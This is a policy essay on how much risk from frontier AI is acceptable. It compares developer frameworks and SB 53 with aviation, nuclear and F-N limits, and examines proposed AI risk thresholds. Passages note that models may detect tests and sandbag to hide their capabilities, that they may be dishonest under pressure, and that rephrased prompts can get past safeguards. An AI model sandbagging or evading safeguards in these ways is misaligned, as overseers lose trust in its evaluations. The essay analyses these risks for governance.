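Many harms that people already attribute to AI cannot meet such definitions. A biased hiring system may cost thousands of people a job without injuring anyone. Governments can use AI to watch their citizens, and campaigns can use it to manipulate voters, without destroying any property. Damage to courts, schools or the press may build up over years without any identifiable incident.

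Some slow harms can kill enough people to reach even the highest company figures. If a model had 500 million users and its bad advice raised each user's annual risk of death by one in 100,000, it would cause about 5,000 additional deaths a year. That is within OpenAI's "thousands", but the deaths would not come from a single event, and it would be hard to identify which ones the model had caused.

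OpenAI's other criteria would probably keep this harm out of the group of risks it tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from running its course. Bad advice that kills people over many months is not instantaneous, and the developer could presumably correct the model. The last criterion rests on the reasonable idea that society has time to respond to slow harms, but someone has to notice them first, and scattered deaths are easy to miss.

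OpenAI replies that other parts of its "safety stack" deal with lesser harms. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives persuasion as an example. OpenAI handles it through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company also restricts the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that several critics objected when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many problems of persuasion but argued that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He had asked o3, an OpenAI model, to evaluate the company's reasoning, and its output included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

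OpenAI is right that one policy need not cover everything. Preparing for an engineered plague and testing for bias are different work, and putting both in one document would not improve either. But OpenAI's other safeguards come with fewer public commitments. The Preparedness Framework describes the abilities at which a model needs stronger protection, while a ban on political campaigning sets no limit on how persuasive a model may become before the company holds it back.

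### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how many risks the framework covers and how firmly it commits OpenAI to act on them. To assess coverage, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They then checked which of those categories the framework prioritises.

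For the second question, the researchers used affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes easier or harder for its users. They classified passages of the framework by whether the text demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses a particular action. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. They classified the passages separately for OpenAI's chief executive, the internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and the board committee that oversees safety.

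The researchers found that the framework does not demand an evaluation of any risk. It requests some evaluation in three of the 24 risk categories and some research in another three. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, which include discrimination, surveillance at scale, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. Even where the framework requests evaluation, it leaves gaps. For example, it requests tests of whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, but not with powerful explosives or autonomous weapons.

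Coggins and colleagues also concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. The 2023 version had a Medium level below High. OpenAI dropped Medium in 2025 because it played no practical part in the company's decisions. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI released o1 after rating it Medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks.

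Finally, the researchers find that OpenAI's chief executive can release even more dangerous models. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models that reach the High or Critical threshold, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse such a decision, which the researchers classify as a request for oversight and not a demand. They argue that OpenAI should test for many more risks, require safeguards at lower capability levels and rely less on one person's judgement. They also think the company's criteria exclude too much, because a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable.

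The finding that the framework demands nothing results partly from the method. The researchers describe the framework as materially "nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strictly worded. The count of 24 categories also gives equal weight to very different problems. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together are one category, and the rights and welfare of AI systems are another. A policy could cover only three categories and still address a large share of the deaths that AI might cause.

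"Encourages" is also a strong word for how the framework treats Medium models. The framework requires no special safeguards for them, which is closer to allowing their release than to encouraging it. In April 2025, OpenAI held that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards. If that was correct, releasing a Medium model was not reckless. The finding about the chief executive's authority is better supported, because it comes directly from the framework's rules.

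Since the study appeared, SB 53 has given some of OpenAI's promises legal force, because the state can fine a large developer that fails to follow its published framework. But the company designated the newer Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, so breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework would probably not lead to a fine.

### Proposals to redraft SB 53

The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written shortly before the bill's final passage, urged legislators to correct the "fundamental mischaracterization of risk" in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. It also criticised "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" and "no meaningful human oversight" as vague standards that employees could easily invoke to block their dismissal. The Binance case supports the complaint about vagueness, since careful readers could disagree about whether anyone was overseeing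 the tool.

The post proposed several changes, including a sentence clarifying that a developer has no new reporting duties when an unaffiliated company or person modifies its model. Without that sentence, the post argued, the state might fine a developer for failing to describe changes it didn't know about. The final law omits the sentence but may not need it, because the duty to publish a report arises when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

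It is harder to say whether the definition covers harm from modified models. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, someone else removes the safeguards, and terrorists use the result to make a biological weapon that kills people. The release arguably contributed to the deaths, so the developer may have to assess this risk in advance even if it owes no report on the modified version. The proposed sentence would not have changed that.

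Other proposals concerned employees who report dangers. The post recommended that an employee have to show some initial evidence linking the report to the dismissal before a court could intervene, and that confidential legal advice about such reports stay confidential. It also objected to the $500 million revenue threshold, because a model is no safer when a small company trains it, but conceded that there might be no easy fix.

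Advocates of stricter regulation focus on the duties that follow from the definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that developers do not have to reduce the catastrophic risks they find. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also judges the law insufficient and points to nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and safety committees as well as reports.

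The wording of the definition would matter much more if the law required developers to reduce risk. At present, a developer that leaves human-directed cyberattacks out of its assessment avoids some paperwork. If the law required safeguards against every catastrophic risk, the same omission could leave the developer with no legal duty to guard against such attacks. But if the law counted every cyberattack in which a model helped a person, developers would have to consider a great deal of ordinary programming assistance, because people use the same skills to repair software and to break into it.

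## How other industries set acceptable risk, and proposals to do so for AI

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works limit how likely an accident of a given severity may be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, their limits range from a one in a million to a one in 100 billion chance per year. Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers set similar limits, mainly to help them choose capability thresholds rather than to decide directly whether to release a model. Few people have since proposed numbers for acceptable AI risk, and those numbers measure different things.

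### One in a billion per flight-hour

Koessler and colleagues report that the limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board.

Aviation regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million hours of flight, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to be at least as safe. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the one-in-10-million rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per hour. The European regulator concedes in its guidance that the number 100 was arbitrary, but anyone can follow the calculation and dispute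 the assumption.

An AI developer could not simply copy the figure, because it is a rate per hour and the number of catastrophes it allows grows with use. If a billion people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, it would run for 52 billion hours a year and, at one catastrophe per billion hours, cause 52 catastrophes.

People also accept much higher risks when those in danger have volunteered. A former ExxonMobil engineer compares such risks in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay for MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance that a space mission will kill its crew. In a well-run American refinery, the highest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is a yearly chance of very roughly one in 10,000 that one person will die, which the engineer notes is close to an average American's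 chance of dying in a car crash. Most people whom an AI-assisted attack might kill would not have volunteered for the risk, so the limits that protect the public are the better comparison.

### Nuclear plants and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Britain's nuclear regulator uses two thresholds for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a person living nearby. It considers a risk above one in 10,000 too high, and it does not normally press for further improvements if the risk is below one in a million.

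Between the two figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The rule goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died in an underground collapse. An employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, a valve that prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years would prevent 0.2 deaths, which is worth $2.7 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death. The operator could refuse to buy the valve for $100 million, but would have to buy it for $1 million and probably for $4 million, since a cost slightly above the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate.

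Fixed limits give a company no reason to reduce risk further once it is below them, a weakness that ALARP corrects. Under ALARP, an AI developer would have to add a cheap and effective filter even if its model already met the limit. The rule also needs an upper limit, because otherwise a company could keep running a very dangerous system on the grounds that making it safer would cost too much.

Limits on the risk to each person don't cap the number of people a single accident can kill. Suppose each of the 10,000 people in a town has a one in a million chance a year of dying in an accident at the local plant. The plant might kill one person a century on average, or it might kill the whole town once in a million years. The risk to each resident is the same in both cases, but most people would regard the second very differently.

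### The F-N diagram

Regulators deal with this problem by plotting accidents on an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales rise by factors of ten. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, so larger accidents must be rarer.

The Dutch limit for nuclear plants, which Koessler and colleagues describe, allows an accident with at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years. If the number of deaths is twice as high, the permitted frequency is four times lower, and if it is ten times as high, the frequency is 100 times lower. In general:

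maximum frequency per year = 10⁻³ ÷ N²

Dividing 0.001 by the square of the number of deaths gives 4 in 10 million a year for 50 deaths and one in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths.

The next table applies the limit to an invented plant that could have three kinds of accident. Since F counts accidents with at least N deaths, each figure in the fourth column also includes the larger accidents.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency a year | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Dutch limit |
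|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 10 | 5 in a million | 5.2 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Large leak | 50 | 2 in 10 million | 2.05 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Explosion | 1,000 | 5 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The plant fails because of the explosion, which its owner would have to make five times rarer. The explosion accounts for only about 8% of the deaths the plant would cause on average, so a regulator who cared only about average deaths would start with the small leak. Under the Dutch formula, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each, perhaps because a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community.

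On this diagram, a severity threshold is a vertical line, because it sets no limit on frequency. California's is at 50 casualties, if injuries count as deaths, and OpenAI's is somewhere in the thousands.

Regulators who do limit frequency disagree about where the sloping line should be. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths was intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch formula allows the same accident only once in 2.5 million years, a limit 500 times stricter. The two differ partly because the British figure marks only the top of the range in which ALARP applies. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the limits in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite differ by a factor of 100,000. So an AI regulator couldn't just look up the right number, though even the most lenient limit in the survey,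 one in a million a year, is strict.

### Using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. In one of their examples, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they don't specify either amount.

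To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that somebody seriously attempts such an attack once every ten years. The model may then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 0.1 percentage points (0.1 attempts a year × 0.001 = 0.0001). Specialists judge which capabilities would have that effect, such as guiding a novice through a particular laboratory step, and the developer sets its capability threshold just below that point.

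The developer can then test each new model without recalculating the risk, but it has to revisit the threshold when the conditions it was based on change. If attempts became ten times as common, the permitted increase would fall to 0.01 percentage points, and a previously acceptable model might exceed it.

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds mainly because these are more principled than capability thresholds, which are a proxy for the harm people care about. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare dangers. If its cyberattack threshold permits 100 times as many expected deaths as its biological one, the company can justify the difference or move staff and money to preventing cyberattacks.

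Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has finished an expensive model, that whatever risk the model poses must be acceptable. The company can still choose how to meet the limit, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, restricting who may use the model, or helping to pay for better vaccines.

### Whether the estimates are reliable enough

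The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. Estimates of biological risk were disputed long before large language models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory could start a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. That range is wide, and critics also contested the assumptions behind it.

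Aviation engineers can't directly measure a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, they would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Instead, they measure the failure rate of each part and multiply the rates. If one system fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup once in 10,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, provided that the failures are independent. Independence is hard to achieve in AI. An attacker who finds wording that gets past a model's training may get past its filter with the same wording, so multiplying the two failure rates could make the system look much safer than it is.

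Researchers made some progress in 2025 and 2026 by breaking the problem into smaller questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from the risk without AI, divides a scenario into steps, and estimates how a model with given test results would change each step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses structured estimates of how AI changes what attackers do and achieve. It offers indicators that developers and officials can measure and monitor, rather than a single definitive threshold.

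Cyberattacks suit this approach because they happen often enough to provide evidence. The paper describes a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Analysts can count such campaigns and compare them with earlier ones, but they have no such record for engineered pandemics. The objection has therefore weakened since 2024 for cyberattacks, but it is nearly as strong as before for biological weapons and loss of control. Even for cyberattacks, many of the numbers come from expert judgement.

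How precise an estimate has to be depends on how far it is from the limit. Suppose analysts put the chance of a disaster between one in 20 and one in 2,000 a year. If the limit is one in a million, the risk is at least 500 times too high, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the limit is one in 200, the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is above or below it. A capability threshold with a wide safety margin is then more useful, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

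### A technology with many uses

Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear reactor produces electricity, and a government can weigh that benefit against a short list of possible accidents. The same AI model may help design medicines, write software and plan a cyberattack, so no single comparison of benefits and risks covers all its uses.

The variety of AI's uses also makes it easy to miss dangers, and leaving a possible accident out of an F-N diagram amounts to assuming it can't happen. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

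A regulator could set a separate limit for each kind of harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended in an interview with NDTV that governments set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". A limit should also be stricter when analysts have examined fewer scenarios, as Koessler and colleagues advise. If a developer has assessed five routes to disaster and suspects that there are 20 of similar importance, the five together should account for no more than a quarter of the total risk allowed. Nobody knows the real number of routes, but even a rough estimate of the risk from the missing ones is better than counting it as zero.

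### The incentive to estimate low

A company that must keep risk below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. NASA had this problem with the space shuttle. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it closer to one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two of them lost the vehicle and crew, a rate of about one in 68.

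Developers can also cheat on capability thresholds, for example by testing a model carelessly and reporting that it failed the test. But outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test in weeks, whereas they can't check an estimated risk of one in a million a year by waiting to see what happens. This difference is a good reason not to let a company's own risk estimate decide a release.

Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate would help, because critics could see that a low result depended on, say, an improbably small number of attackers. Outside control would help more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient limit, but someone independent would also have to check the company's risk estimate,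 since it could still be too low.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The fourth objection is that any numerical limit depends on contested values. Even the slope of a line on an F-N diagram is a moral choice that no experiment can settle. If the Dutch formula divided by N instead of N², starting from the same limit for ten deaths, it would allow an accident with 1,000 deaths once in ten million years instead of once in a billion.

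People who agree about large accidents may still disagree about who should bear the risk. The Berkeley recommendations note that infrastructure damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic elsewhere. A company in California that releases a model worldwide decides who bears the risk on behalf of people who had no say.

A developer accepts some risk with every release anyway, so the objection is a weak argument against stating a number but a much stronger one against letting companies choose it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately best placed to set risk thresholds, though they want companies to start without waiting for them. Governments have made slow progress. A year later, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

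### Berkeley's 25 percentage points

In February 2025, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which contains some of the few specific numbers proposed for AI. But most of its thresholds describe capabilities, and some of its examples use placeholders instead of numbers, such as a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control of AI. The researchers wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds that developers could start using despite scarce evidence.

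Under one proposal for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack, for example from 10% to 35%. The same threshold applies to improvements in the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan. Where a study compares novices with experts, the limit is half the gap between them, as long as that is at least 10 percentage points. If novices score 20% and experts 60%, a model that brings novices to 40% reaches the limit.

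Researchers can measure these effects in an uplift study, in which some volunteers get a model and internet access and others get only the internet. The results are often imprecise. With 25 people in each group, of whom about 30% succeed, the margin of error is around 25 percentage points, so the true rise could be 35 points when the measured rise is ten. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 160 people in each group. The Berkeley researchers recommend further testing with a larger sample if the range of plausible results overlaps the threshold.

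Their figure limits the chance of success once someone has decided to attack, not the chance of an attack. In the earlier example, with one attempt every ten years, a rise of 25 percentage points would add one successful attack every 40 years, which is 250 times the hypothetical limit of one in 10,000 a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, because experts in these studies usually grade written plans, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. The researchers did not derive the 25 points from an acceptable number of deaths. They describe the figure as roughly equivalent to one of Anthropic's earlier warning levels, and recommend adding an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

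The researchers argue that some thresholds should apply to a model regardless of its safeguards, because users can often get around a model's restrictions or remove them with further training. They also advise setting thresholds well below the level of human experts, especially for models whose weights the developer will publish, since it cannot withdraw those models later.

Their other main figure concerns deception. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is safe, they would treat it as an intolerable risk once it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that recognises tests could deliberately do badly on them and hide what it can do. MIRI's engineer calls such problems hidden failures and compares them to a flat spare tyre, which a driver discovers only when he needs it.

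The researchers have less confidence in this threshold, partly because a model could pretend not to recognise the tests and keep scoring 50%. It is also a poor measure of risk by itself, because a model that recognises tests easily but can't do anything dangerous would exceed it. It works best as a warning that a developer's other test results may be wrong.

### Stuart Russell's limit for extinction

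Russell has proposed much lower numbers for the most extreme outcomes. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asks companies for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, a level he calls "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

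These are limits on the risk itself, unlike the Berkeley thresholds. Russell also wrote in a statement to the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe.

The comparison with nuclear power is loose. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's figure for an acceptable risk of meltdown as one in a million a year, not one in ten million. US regulators' working goal is much more lenient than either figure, at one case of severe core damage per reactor every 10,000 years. Russell could still defend his limit for extinction without a precise nuclear figure, because extinction is so much worse than a meltdown.

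A regulator would also have to specify the time period before anyone could apply the limit. Russell concludes in the interview that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", at a time when some chief executives put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Dividing 10% by his limits gives a factor of 10 million to 100 million. His figures would be right if the 10% were spread over about a century, or roughly one in 1,000 a year. The systems would far exceed his limits by either calculation.

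A limit of this kind has one historical precedent, from the Manhattan Project. MIRI's engineer recounts that some of the project's scientists feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance was higher than three in a million. Compton could apply his limit because his colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligent AI.

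| Source | What the number limits | Limit | Period or unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Increase in the likelihood of a given harm | Left blank | Left blank |
| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | Increase in an attacker's chance of success | 25 percentage points | Each attempt |
| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | A model's success at telling tests from real use | 60% | Each judgement |
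| Russell, in the Future of Life Institute's index | Loss of control of AI | 1 in 100 million | A year |
| Russell, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Probably a year |
| Compton, as told by MIRI | Igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million | The whole project |

Russell's limits are lenient by Dutch standards, though they may look extreme. The Dutch formula allows a one-in-a-billion chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and Russell would allow the same chance of everyone dying. Extending the Dutch formula to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about one in 60 sextillion (6 × 10²²) per year. No evidence could show that a technology was that safe, and the regulators who set the formula were thinking of accidents at power stations.

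Koch's summary of his argument supports Russell's limit, an extinction risk of one in 100 million, by comparing it to the risk from an asteroid. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so under this limit AI would add about as much danger as such impacts already pose.

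## What developers and regulators say about acceptable risk

None of the leading AI developers has adopted a yearly limit like the ones Russell proposed. Their policies use phrases such as "acceptable levels" and "sufficiently minimize" instead of probabilities, and it is rarely clear what would violate the policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It now reports on the risk every few months and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before they release it, using criteria they write themselves.

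### Phrases in place of a probability

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic never specified those levels, and in practice its staff judged whether the safeguards were adequate instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, quotes the standard for models that could help with known weapons. The safeguards had to make people with realistic access and resources "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe.

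Outsiders can test that standard, at least roughly. If somebody published a prompt that every time made the model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the safeguards would have failed. A prompt that worked once in five attempts would be harder to judge, because the standard doesn't define "consistently" numerically. Neither prompt would show that the risk of a catastrophe had become unacceptable, since that risk also depends on how many people want a nerve agent and could follow the instructions.

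The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and changed its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". For most of the time the gap was open, the company was promising to keep risks acceptable. But it had never specified whether a "low" risk was acceptable, so it is unclear whether it broke that promise.

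OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capabilities. Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" implies that the company may stop earlier. British nuclear operators may also stop earlier, but only when the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. OpenAI has no comparable test. According to the SaferAI study, OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways of checking them without committing to any, and it does not specify how much security is enough.

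Even an attack would not prove that OpenAI had broken this promise. An attack might happen by bad luck after a company had reduced the yearly chance to one in 10,000, and a company that had left the chance at one in ten would probably get through the first year without one. If OpenAI had named a maximum chance, critics could compare it with their own estimates.

Anthropic's current policy recommends measures that would keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them on its own, so a high risk would not breach the policy. The policy also says, for example, that once a model could help people with basic training make known weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

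This standard has the advantage of applying to the developer's reasoning, in which a critic can find flaws without waiting for a disaster. For example, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. However, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to act on such findings. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

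Other companies are vaguer still. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. Google DeepMind has no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals of its own, because it considers its thresholds for this risk exploratory. Cohere and NVIDIA include likelihood in their policies. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and how hard a problem is to observe. But the SaferAI researchers found no company that combined severity and likelihood into a limit on the risk it would accept.

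### Why a benchmark score is not a risk tolerance

xAI comes closest to a numerical rule for releasing a model. In its August 2025 framework, it set two conditions. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry in an internal test, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

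Anyone who has the tests can easily check these limits, but they don't cap the chance of harm. Suppose a model meets the first condition by answering only 4% of the restricted questions. An attacker who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 56% chance of getting an answer, if the attempts were independent. That answer might be useless or might supply the one step he was missing. The model's score would also be the same whether ten or 10,000 people were trying to build a weapon, although the risk would be about 1,000 times higher with 10,000.

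The second condition is even less like a risk tolerance. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the tests would pass, and nobody knows how dishonesty in short tests relates to the chance that a model escapes human control. To turn either score into a tolerance, xAI would have to estimate how often a model with that score would contribute to a disaster, then state what rate it would accept.

The SaferAI researchers report that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. xAI seems to be an exception, with a lenient limit of one in 20.

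xAI has also shown how easily a company can drop such limits. The February 2025 draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those in the draft, and the final version in August left the thresholds out. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But a limit that a company can delete after its model has passed it offers little protection.

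Most of the other numbers in company policies concern the speed of AI research. One OpenAI threshold is a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerous acceleration, but replaced it in September 2025 with "historical rates". Anthropic still uses a doubling. The companies have good reason to track research speed, since faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner, but these thresholds do not specify how much danger the companies would accept.

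### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while its rivals carried on without them, the rivals would set the pace of development. The careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic admits this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

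The argument depends on two predictions, that competitors would not slow down and that the world would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind. Competitors do sometimes slow down. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks. The second prediction may be true, but it is a convenient conclusion for a company whose revenue depends on keeping up, and every competitor could say the same about itself.

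Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet its future security requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

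The company decided that setting easy requirements for the next capability levels would undermine the policy's purpose, even though doing so would technically have kept its promise.

### Risk reports and marginal risk

Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months instead of keeping risk below a limit. The report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of danger, give an overall assessment, and explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may report that a risk is high, but that finding would not by itself stop the company from releasing the model.

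When the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, Anthropic may argue that its own marginal risk is small, meaning that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models unavoidably pose. If it relies partly on this argument, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

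The policy also requires extra approval when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report, but in these cases the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve it too. However, the policy does not define "major", so the executives could avoid this check by presenting the comparison with competitors as minor.

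Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it develops a model that can automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors all have strong safeguards, it will also delay if necessary to match them. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it has made no binding promise to stop in the one that worries it most, a close race against careless rivals.

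Anthropic's earlier promise to pause had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, points out that even the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. In 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless believed that the promise was binding, and the company did not correct them.

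Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies a release anyway would attract less attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding similar reports.

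They became more favourable on closer reading. Retaining the old promise might have tempted Anthropic to understate its marginal risk to use the exception, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not honour. They also valued the reports' coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they noted that the company still largely evaluates its own work, and argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, the usual solution to such problems.

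That last criticism is persuasive. Anthropic gives a reason why stopping alone might be unwise, but no reason why it should be the judge of when its own risks are worth taking.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The 186-page report assesses four dangers: AI systems that sabotage important work, automated research, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and new kinds of these weapons.

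Anthropic raised its rating of sabotage risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, although it thought the evidence probably still supported "very low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the rating for known weapons also rose to "low" because of the gap in the filters.

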